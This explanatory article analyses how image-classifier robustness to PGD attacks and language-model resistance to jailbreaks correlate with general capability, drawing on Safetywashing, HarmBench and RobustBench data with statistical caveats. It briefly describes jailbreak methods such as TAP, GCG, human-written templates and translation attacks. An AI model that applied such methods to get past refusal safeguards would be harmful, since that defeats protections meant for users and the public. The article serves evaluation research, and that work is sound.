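# How adversarial robustness in vision models and jailbreak robustness in language models correlate with general capability

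## The two kinds of robustness and how capability is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Researchers study it mainly in image classifiers and language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. An image classifier fails when small changes to a picture make it assign the wrong category. A language model fails when a specially built request, called a jailbreak, gets it to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Some studies report that more accurate image classifiers resist attacks better, but that more capable language models do not resist jailbreaks better. Both findings depend on which models the researchers compare and which attacks they use, and a different choice can reverse the sign of the correlation. Much of the comparison uses a method from *Safetywashing*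 (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to dozens of language models and image classifiers.

### Adversarial examples in images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. Studying these attacks requires a limit on what the attacker may do. For images, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Digital images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel at once, moving each value up or down by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the range.

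*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Ren and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers at 8/255, twice the leaderboard's budget, so robust accuracies from the two works are not directly comparable.

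Finding a harmful change within the budget is an optimisation problem, and the standard way to attack it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of both attack and defence. A classifier has a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with parameters θ does worse on image x with correct label y. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the image to raise it. At each step PGD computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that increases the loss, and shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount α in that direction. If a pixel has now strayed outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted value; this is the projection. Then the cycle repeats:

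$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here S is the set of permitted changes and Π is the projection. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, but when Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which is a large part of why PGD became a standard test.

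Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can change each image within the budget. The attacker can also leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The gap can be wide. For example, the top CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues show had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%.

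Even that second figure is only an upper bound. Finding the true value would require proving that no permitted change to an image causes a mistake, which takes too much computation for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. A weak attack causes fewer mistakes, so it makes the classifier look more robust than it is. RobustBench therefore runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks.

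Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence by training the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part represents the attacker, who finds the permitted change δ that most raises the loss on each image x drawn from the data 𝒟. The outer part represents the trainer, who chooses the parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered versions. If the worst-case loss came close to zero, no permitted attack would work, but real networks fall well short of that. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, but lists reduced accuracy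 among its drawbacks.

### Jailbreaks in language models

In refusal training, developers teach language models to decline harmful requests, mostly by training them further on examples and on feedback about their replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. The attacker can put the request inside a story, add a string of odd characters to it or spread it over a conversation. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of ε, because the altered text need not resemble the original. There is also no single correct label, so researchers have to decide what counts as a failure.

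The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack gets the forbidden output. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark several of whose creators also worked on *Safetywashing*, define it for a forbidden behaviour y, an attack method g and a target model f as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),\,y\right)$$

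where x₁ to x_N are the attack's test prompts, f_T(xᵢ) is the model's reply up to a length of T tokens (word fragments), and c is a classifier that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. HarmBench fixes T at 512, because the length of the reply alone could shift the success rates in earlier work by up to 30%. For most behaviours the classifier is itself a language model, which Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose.

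HarmBench contains 510 behaviours that break laws or widely shared norms, in areas such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Of these, 100 are for developing attacks and defences and 410 are for testing them. Ren and colleagues give the benchmark's size as 410, the number in the test set.

An attack counts as successful if the model did the forbidden thing or clearly tried to, even if the computer code it wrote would not run. This rule keeps a model's competence out of the measurement of its safety. If only working answers counted, a weak model that agreed to help but failed at the task would pass as robust, and robustness would seem to decline as models improved. The exception is copyright, where the classifier checks whether the protected text appears, so a model that cannot recall the text passes.

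Success rates from different sources are hard to compare. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the replies in three ways. One attack, which translates the request into a little-used language, had a success rate of 96.0% when success meant that the reply contained no stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when another language model scored whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

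The number of tries matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, though each attempt is no more effective. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that two success rates support a conclusion about relative safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measure of its quantity. A correlation across models requires at least the same attack, judge and number of attempts for every model.

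### Fixed tests, transfer attacks and adaptive attacks

The attacker's knowledge of the target affects measured robustness as much as the counting rule does. A fixed test set is a collection of inputs prepared once and used on every model. A transfer attack is built against one model and reused unchanged on others. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular model and defence under test.

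PGD in its usual form needs the target's own gradients, which makes it what NIST calls a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the system. An attacker can also adapt without seeing inside a model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack (2026)* describes attacks in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. This lets the attacker exploit weaknesses revealed by successive replies, which a prompt from a fixed set cannot do.

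The same network can score very differently under the two regimes. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained was 46% accurate against their strongest direct attack and more than 64% accurate against transfer attacks. In language models the difference can be larger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and found none robust. Earlier evaluations of those defences had mostly used static prompts or weak optimisers.

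The difference between transfer attacks and gradient-based attacks affects the comparison between images and language. Ren and colleagues group jailbreaks with PGD as "dynamic" attacks, as opposed to static test sets. But the three sets of jailbreaks in their main results are all transfer attacks from HarmBench, whereas PGD uses the classifier's own gradients. A model can resist a transfer attack partly because it differs from the model the attack was built on, which doesn't protect it against an attack that uses its own gradients.

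### From benchmark scores to a capabilities correlation

Safetywashing is presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Differential safety progress is an improvement in safety beyond what a rise in general capability would bring. Telling them apart requires knowing how closely a safety score correlates with capability, which Ren and colleagues estimate from the scores of existing models.

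They begin with a table of n models by b benchmarks. The main analysis covers 26 chat models, meaning models trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, and 12 benchmarks. Among these are MMLU, with exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, with school mathematics problems. A separate analysis covers 27 base models, which have not had that further training. If R_ij is the raw score of model i on benchmark j, the next step standardises each column by subtracting its mean μ_j and dividing by its standard deviation σ_j:

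$$B_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Every benchmark now has mean 0 and variance 1, so a test with widely scattered scores does not swamp the others. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the models differ most. In symbols, the first principal component is the set of benchmark weights w, of total length 1, that gives the weighted sums the greatest variance:

$$PC_1 = \underset{\lVert w\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Var}(Bw)$$

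Most of the benchmarks rise and fall together, so the result resembles a weighted average in which a benchmark counts for more if it moves with the rest. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B\cdot PC_1)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} B_{ij}\,(PC_1)_j$$

Among the chat models, capability scores run from −7.56 for the smallest, Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Zero is the average of this set, and the scores have no meaning outside it. The component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a single score captures most of the differences between models but leaves out a fair amount. Across the base models, the component has a 96.5% rank correlation with training compute, which Ren and colleagues estimate as six times the number of parameters times the number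 of training tokens.

The last step brings in safety. Ren and colleagues first turn every safety measure so that higher means safer; an attack success rate becomes an attack failure rate, one minus the original. They then compute the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores, which compares only the order of the models. With no ties, and with dᵢ as the difference between model i's rank on capability and its rank on safety, the formula is

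$$\text{Capabilities correlation} = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}$$

A correlation of 100% means that the capability and safety rankings match exactly, and −100% means that they are exactly reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. Because the correlation uses only ranks, it would be 100% even if each more capable model were only slightly safer. The slope also matters because it measures how much the safety score changes for a given change in capability.

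Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with capability below 40% as low. As a reference for what counts as high, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average across the chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. On this view, a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hardly distinct from another capability test.

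The 40% threshold is a convention, and it is imprecise with so few models. If capability and safety were unrelated, 26 independent models would still produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty. The models are also not independent, because eight of the 26 chat models belong to one family, Qwen-1.5, and models in a family tend to share training data and methods. A badly built benchmark can also produce a low correlation, so a low value does not show that a benchmark is good. Researchers disagree about what role the method should play in choosing safety research.

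The paper exists in two versions with somewhat different procedures. In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues build a matrix of the Spearman correlations between every pair of benchmarks and take the weights from its leading eigenvector v, so the capabilities scores are Bv. The largest eigenvalue divided by the number of benchmarks gives the share of variance in the rankings that the component explains. With Pearson correlations, v would be exactly the first principal component, but using ranks makes the weights less sensitive to outliers. This version covers 14 benchmarks, 24 base models and 22 chat models. The capability benchmarks it adds include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other version examines GPQA as a safety benchmark, for research on how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations depend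 on the models and benchmarks used.

Ren and colleagues measure an image classifier's capability only by its accuracy on one collection of photographs, ImageNet. This is much narrower than a language model's capabilities score, which is a component drawn from a dozen varied tests and reflects knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The PGD test also uses ImageNet, so a classifier's capability and robustness scores come from the same task, and the capability score sets an upper limit on the robustness score. A language model's capabilities score has no such built-in connection to its jailbreak resistance.

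## Correlations across existing image classifiers

The two versions of *Safetywashing* report opposite results for image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tend to be less robust in the preprint but more robust in the NeurIPS version. In both versions, Ren and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers using PGD with a budget of 8/255, but the sets of classifiers differed.

### One attack, two signs

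In the preprint, Ren and colleagues compare ImageNet accuracy with two safety measures. One is accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed test set of unaltered photographs. Its makers chose them by adversarial filtering, which means keeping the photographs that an existing classifier gets wrong. Across 63 classifiers with ordinary training, ImageNet-A accuracy has a 97.9% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet-A adds little to an ordinary accuracy test.

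The other measure, robust accuracy under PGD, has a correlation of −41.8% with ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that static test sets may be more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. But the two correlations come from different classifiers as well as different tests. On the PGD list, 63 of the 64 entries had adversarial training. The exception, an ordinary ResNet-50, is the only classifier on both lists. The difference between 97.9% and −41.8% could therefore come from the test, the training or both.

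Four networks of the ResNet family also make up about four fifths of the PGD list, because each appears once for every budget at which its developers trained it. Developers trained most of the entries against a different kind of attack from the one in the test. The test uses an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately. For 42 entries, the training used an L2 budget, which limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. These L2 budgets run from 0.01 to 5, whereas changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12. Training at an L2 budget of 0.01 is therefore close to ordinary training and hardly prepares a network for the test.

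For the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues kept only the robust networks with L∞ training budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. Their list has twelve distinct networks that fit, all of which are also among the preprint's 64. They report a "strong correlation" between clean and robust accuracy in this group but give no coefficient. With only twelve networks, even if they were independent, a Spearman correlation would have to exceed about 59% to be unlikely to arise by chance. Half of the twelve are older ResNets and half are newer designs (vision transformers, Swin transformers and ConvNeXts), so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between two generations of network.

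Ren and colleagues add that all the classifiers with ordinary training do poorly under attack, and they conclude that greater capability alone does not solve the problem. They treat ImageNet-A as a safety benchmark in the preprint, but in the NeurIPS version it is one of the two benchmarks they use to compute a classifier's capability score.

### How mixing training budgets reverses a correlation

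Networks trained against larger image perturbations usually have lower clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with ordinary training that has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that has 64.02% and 34.96%. When researchers pool networks trained against perturbations of different sizes, this trade-off can make the correlation between clean and robust accuracy negative, even if bigger networks do better on both measures at every perturbation size.

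In an example with invented numbers, someone trains a small and a large network at each of three budgets (low, middle and high), then runs the same attack on all six. Rank 1 is the lowest accuracy, and d is the difference between a network's two ranks.

| Network (invented) | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean rank | Robust rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 66% | 2% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
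| Small | Middle | 58% | 12% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Small | High | 44% | 18% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Large | Low | 74% | 4% | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | Middle | 68% | 20% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Large | High | 56% | 28% | 2 | 6 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 50, so the Spearman correlation across all six is

$$1-\frac{6\times 50}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1-\frac{300}{210} \approx -0.43$$

or −43% in the notation of Ren and colleagues. Yet the large network beats the small one on both measures at each budget. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The result also depends on how many budgets stay in the pool. Without the two low-budget networks, the correlation among the remaining four is exactly 0. At any single budget it is +1, although with only two networks that means no more than that the same one wins twice.

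The preprint's list resembles the full table, with a few networks repeated at many budgets. The NeurIPS selection resembles the table with most of the budgets removed, though it still includes two, with nine of its twelve networks trained at 4/255 and three at 8/255. Because the preprint's list contains all twelve, the negative sign must come from the entries that the NeurIPS version leaves out.

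Both correlations can be correct because they measure different things. The pooled correlation covers models whose developers chose very different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. The correlation within a narrow range of budgets is more relevant to safetywashing, because it comes closer to showing whether better models are also more robust when trained against the same attack.

### Classifiers with ordinary training

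*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported an earlier negative result from 18 ImageNet classifiers, none of them adversarially trained. They included AlexNet (2012, 56.9% accuracy) and NASNet (2017, 82.7%). Strong attacks almost always succeeded on nearly all of the classifiers, so Su and colleagues could not rank them by success rate. They instead searched for the smallest change that would fool each classifier, using only images it had first classified correctly. The size of that change rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the classifier's error rate, so classifiers with fewer errors were easier to fool. Su and colleagues concluded that pursuing accuracy alone sacrifices robustness.

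Here too, the trend across all the networks differs from the trend within design families. Networks from the same family had similar robustness, and architecture mattered more than size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to L∞ changes. None of the 18 networks had any defence, so the study only compares how fragile they were.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison and found the opposite, a positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness. It evaluated 326 public ImageNet models, including some with adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues attacked each model with PGD and with FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD, and divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy weakens the built-in link between the two accuracies, because a model no longer scores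 higher just for having more correct answers before the attack. They also compared their measure with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, and it led to very similar conclusions.

The two studies differ in their models, their attacks and their definitions of robustness, so no single difference explains why the correlation changes sign. Hesse and colleagues find that different ways of raising accuracy have different effects. Training on a larger set of images made both convolutional networks and transformers more accurate, but made the transformers less robust to attack. Adversarial training made models more robust and less accurate.

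### RobustBench at a fixed budget

RobustBench is a better test of the claim about fixed budgets, because each leaderboard evaluates every entry with the same attacks at the same budget, and most entries were trained at or near that budget. The table shows the top five entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and for ImageNet at 4/255, with an ordinary network for comparison. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth and the second is its width.

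| Leaderboard and rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
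| ImageNet, 1 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 2 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ImageNet, 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The network that once led the CIFAR-10 list, with a robust accuracy of 66.56%, is now eleventh. All ten networks above it are more robust, and nine are also more accurate on unaltered images.

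Clean and robust accuracy are positively correlated across each full leaderboard. The Spearman correlation is +0.91 for the 29 robust ImageNet networks that Croce and colleagues list, +0.80 for the 38 CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench, and only +0.49 for the 99 CIFAR-10 entries.

The CIFAR-10 figure is lower partly because the list includes defences that failed. Six entries, including the ordinary network, have robust accuracies below 10%, and five of those six have clean accuracies above 89%. A defence that does nothing barely reduces clean accuracy, so these entries lower the correlation. Without the six, it rises to +0.65. Croce and colleagues also offer many of the listed networks for download in a collection called the Model Zoo, whose 75 robust CIFAR-10 networks have a correlation of +0.79. The collection lacks several early defences with high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy,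 such as one with 92.80% clean and 29.35% robust accuracy. Three reasonable selections from one leaderboard therefore give +0.49, +0.65 and +0.79.

Networks are also selected before they reach the list. RobustBench restricts the defences it considers, because standard attacks can overestimate the robustness of some designs. A defence must generally have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input and run no optimisation loop while classifying. The entries also come from published research, and developers have little reason to publish a classifier that does badly on both measures. Leaving out such classifiers makes the correlation lower than it would be among all classifiers. However, the entries span several years in which methods, networks and datasets all improved, which raises the correlation.

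The entries are also not independent. The second CIFAR-10 entry adds one operation to the first, and the seventh modifies the fourth in the same way. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, so they make these correlations look more certain than they are.

### Extra data and synthetic images

Many of the leading CIFAR-10 networks trained on far more than the dataset's 50,000 training images. Some used real images from elsewhere, and others used synthetic images from a generative model. All of the top ten rely on synthetic images, from 20 million to 300 million each. The leaderboard's column for extra data does not count these, so the first entry is listed as using none, and its 300 million synthetic images are listed in a separate note.

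Splitting the 93 entries with robust accuracies above 10% by their training data changes the picture considerably.

| CIFAR-10 entries with robust accuracy above 10% | Number | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93 | +0.65 |
| Extra real data or synthetic images | 48 | +0.70 |
| Extra real data only | 22 | +0.59 |
| Neither | 45 | −0.01 |
| Neither, and the network is WideResNet-34-10 | 19 | −0.39 |

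Among entries that used only the dataset's own images, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is about zero. This result depends on four early defences with clean accuracies of about 90% or more and robust accuracies below 37%. Without them, the correlation is +0.28. Among the 19 entries that share one network and used no extra data, the correlation is negative, but 19 independent entries would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in ten even if the two accuracies were unrelated. These 19 entries differ mainly in training method, and some methods keep more clean accuracy while others gain more robustness.

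Clean and robust accuracy also rose together within individual papers as training data or network size increased. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) has entries for one network, WideResNet-70-16, trained with and without extra real images. The extra images raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three networks of increasing size, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. Their clean accuracies are 87.35%, 87.50% and 88.74%, and their robust accuracies are 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. From the smallest network to the largest, robust accuracy rose by 7.60 percentage points and clean accuracy by only 1.39.

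The gains from synthetic images may overstate how robust these classifiers would be on new photographs. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that large synthetic datasets contain images much more similar to the test images than the original training images are. A generator that makes many millions of pictures of the same kinds of object will produce some near-duplicates of the test pictures through volume alone, and the paper does not attribute the similarity to a leak of the test set. Robustness improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic counterparts. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on the full dataset.

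Near-duplicates could produce a positive correlation between clean and robust accuracy if they raise both on the same test set, and that correlation would shrink on fresh images. But they can't account for all of the correlation on CIFAR-10, because it is still +0.59 among the 22 entries that use extra real data and no synthetic images.

Near-duplicates of test images are also hard to distinguish from good training examples. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images into ten groups by how closely they resembled the real distribution of CIFAR-10 images. A small network trained on the most realistic group was up to four percentage points more robust than one trained on the least realistic. Realistic images should help on any new photograph, but they will often resemble test images too, so either could explain the gain. The 1% experiment shows which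 synthetic images provide most of the benefit on this test set, but not how much of that benefit would carry over to another. Measuring the same networks' robustness on newly collected photographs would distinguish between the two explanations.

### From correlation to cause

The correlation of +0.91 on ImageNet holds among networks that were already trained to resist attack, so it does not show that making a classifier more accurate without that training would make it more robust. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the table has higher clean accuracy than 19 of the 29 robust networks, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. Adding it to the 29 lowers the correlation only to +0.83, so a high correlation does not rule out a complete exception.

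Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which explains some of the ImageNet figure because clean accuracies there range from 52.92% to 81.48%. This limit does not explain all of the figure, because the least accurate robust network keeps 48% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the network at the top of the leaderboard keeps 76%.

Most of the rest could come from causes that affect both measures, such as network size, training data, design and the general improvement of methods over the years. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that even minor changes to architecture and training had a significant effect on robustness. The most notable was replacing the first stage of the network, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions. A leaderboard that mixes networks with and without such changes can't show how much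 of a difference in robustness is due to any one of them.

The ImageNet leaderboard does contain one close comparison of model sizes, from the same work. Singh and colleagues entered four versions of their modified ConvNeXt, and clean and robust accuracy both rise with each increase in size, from 72.72% and 49.46% for the smallest to 77.00% and 57.70% for the largest. This matches the pattern in the invented example, at a single budget. But four networks cannot show how far the trend continues or how much computation it requires, which would take experiments that vary size, data and training time separately.

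## Correlations across existing language models

In the *Safetywashing* preprint, more capable language models do better against older text attacks and worse against jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, all released with downloadable weights in 2023 or 2024, so the correlations describe one generation of open models. The sample leaves out nearly all the closed commercial models of the time, and every model in it is well behind the best of 2026.

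### Older text attacks and jailbreaks

The older attacks are meant to make a model answer a question wrongly. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples chosen because they fooled the best models of the day. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and adds typos, swapped words, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. These changes were tuned to mislead BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that are much smaller than current ones. AdvGLUE++ uses similar changes tuned to mislead early chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna.

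The jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to carry out the forbidden behaviours in HarmBench. One set uses 1,405 templates that people wrote and circulated. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second language model writes prompts and refines the promising ones. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. The table also includes HarmBench requests without an attack.

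| Test | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability, chat models | Correlation with capability, base models | Correlation with training compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Right answer | 81.5% | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Right answer | 65.5% | – | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Right answer | 45.8% | – | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | No forbidden output | −31.4% | −79.2% | −15.2% |
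| TAP | No forbidden output | −42.8% | −78.7% | −22.5% |
| GCG | No forbidden output | −28.4% | −61.5% | −9.2% |
| Plain harmful requests | No forbidden output | −18.2% | −65.5% | – |

A dash means the preprint gives no overall figure. The compute column covers only the 21 of 26 chat models with a usable estimate of training compute.

AdvGLUE's high correlation with capability has little to do with its attacks, and for these chat models it works mostly as another language test. Ordinary GLUE, on the same tasks, has a correlation of 61.7% with capability, so the adversarial changes made little difference to the correlation. On five of the six GLUE tasks that Ren and colleagues list separately, the adversarial version correlates with capability more strongly than the original does. AdvGLUE++ correlates less strongly than the original on five of the six, so attacks tuned against closer relatives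 of the tested models did weaken the correlation somewhat.

Adversarial pressure had more effect in RuLES, which tests whether a model follows simple rules it is given. In the basic version, the correlation with capability is 41.6%. When a simulated user tries to talk the model out of the rules or disguises a request to break them, the correlation falls to 16.1%, which is close to zero but still positive, unlike the correlations for jailbreaks.

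All six adversarial sets in the table consist of inputs prepared in advance, so the contrast between static and dynamic tests that Ren and colleagues draw in the NeurIPS version can't explain the language results. The clearer difference is in the scoring. On ANLI and the two AdvGLUE sets, a model scores by answering correctly, as on most capability benchmarks, while on HarmBench it scores by not doing what the user asked.

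The same version splits capability into three parts and recalculates the correlations for its 22 chat models. The maths score comes from two benchmarks, the knowledge score from three and the common-sense score from seven.

| Test | Knowledge | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 70.8% | 59.9% | 37.0% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 65.2% | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −37.8% | −29.6% | −22.4% |
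| TAP | −37.9% | −41.5% | −31.5% |
| GCG | −33.9% | −23.8% | −18.8% |

All nine jailbreak correlations are negative, whichever kind of capability goes into the score. They are weaker evidence than nine separate results would be, because the three capability scores rank the same models and tend to rise together. None of the nine passes about ±42%, the threshold beyond which a correlation across 22 independent models would be unlikely to arise by chance.

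### Refusal without an attack

Much of the negative correlation appears even without a jailbreak. Among base models, the correlation between capability and robustness is −65.5% for plain harmful requests and −61.5% for GCG. Base models have had no chat or refusal training, so a low attack success rate is poor evidence of resistance. It may only mean that the model could not produce a recognisable attempt at the request.

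Among chat models, the correlation for plain requests is −18.2%, and the correlations for the jailbreak sets are 10 to 25 percentage points more negative. Jailbreaks may therefore add to the pattern, but the difference between correlations does not measure how much. A more direct test would correlate capability with the rise in each model's success rate when the jailbreak is added.

The correlation also varies with the subject of the request. Of the six categories that Ren and colleagues list for chat models, misinformation has the most negative correlation in all four HarmBench sets, from −35.5% with GCG to −56.8% with TAP. For plain requests in the general harm category, the correlation is slightly positive, at 7.3%. The NeurIPS version gives two values for that category, +0.24 in a table and +0.08 in a figure, so differences of ten or fifteen points between categories do not mean much.

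More capable chat models were more likely to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks on one benchmark and, if anything, less likely to refuse similar requests on another. The first benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, is a suite of security tests for language models that includes direct requests for such help. In the preprint, the correlation between capability and safe responses to these requests is −19.6% for base models but +40.4% for chat models. In the NeurIPS version, the correlations are −0.25 and +0.55. For plain HarmBench requests about cybercrime, the preprint's correlation for chat models is −19.5%.

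### Weak, negative or zero

Ren and colleagues describe the jailbreak correlations as low. In the NeurIPS version, they call capability "anti-correlated" with robustness on HarmBench in one place and jailbreak robustness "uncorrelated" with capability in another. These claims differ because a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less robust.

The chat-model correlations are all negative, and the one for TAP exceeds in magnitude the 40% limit that Ren and colleagues set for a low correlation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is 18% for TAP and 8% for GCG. Among base models, the correlation for human-written jailbreaks reaches 63%, well above the 40% limit.

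The uncertainty from having only 26 models is large. A standard way to estimate it, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose error depends almost entirely on the number of models n:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 26 models, the standard error of z is 1/√23, or 0.209, so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96 × 0.209, or z ± 0.409. For GCG, r is −0.284 and z is −0.292. The interval for z is −0.701 to +0.117, which converts back to a correlation between −0.60 and +0.12. For TAP, r is −0.428 and z is −0.457. The interval for z is −0.866 to −0.049, which gives a correlation between −0.70 and −0.05. The table gives the same calculation for all four HarmBench sets, using 27 models for the base column.

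| Test | Approximate 95% interval, chat models | Approximate 95% interval, base models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.63 to +0.08 | −0.90 to −0.59 |
| TAP | −0.70 to −0.05 | −0.90 to −0.58 |
| GCG | −0.60 to +0.12 | −0.81 to −0.31 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.53 to +0.22 | −0.83 to −0.37 |

For chat models, the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a slightly positive one, except with TAP, where the upper end of the interval is just below zero. The data rule out a strong positive correlation like the one for ANLI. For base models, the correlation is clearly negative.

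Even these intervals are too narrow. The formula slightly understates the error of a rank correlation. It also assumes the models are independent, but the chat models include three versions of Llama 2 and three of Falcon, as well as the eight versions of Qwen-1.5. If the 26 models carry only as much information as 21 independent ones, the interval for TAP includes zero too.

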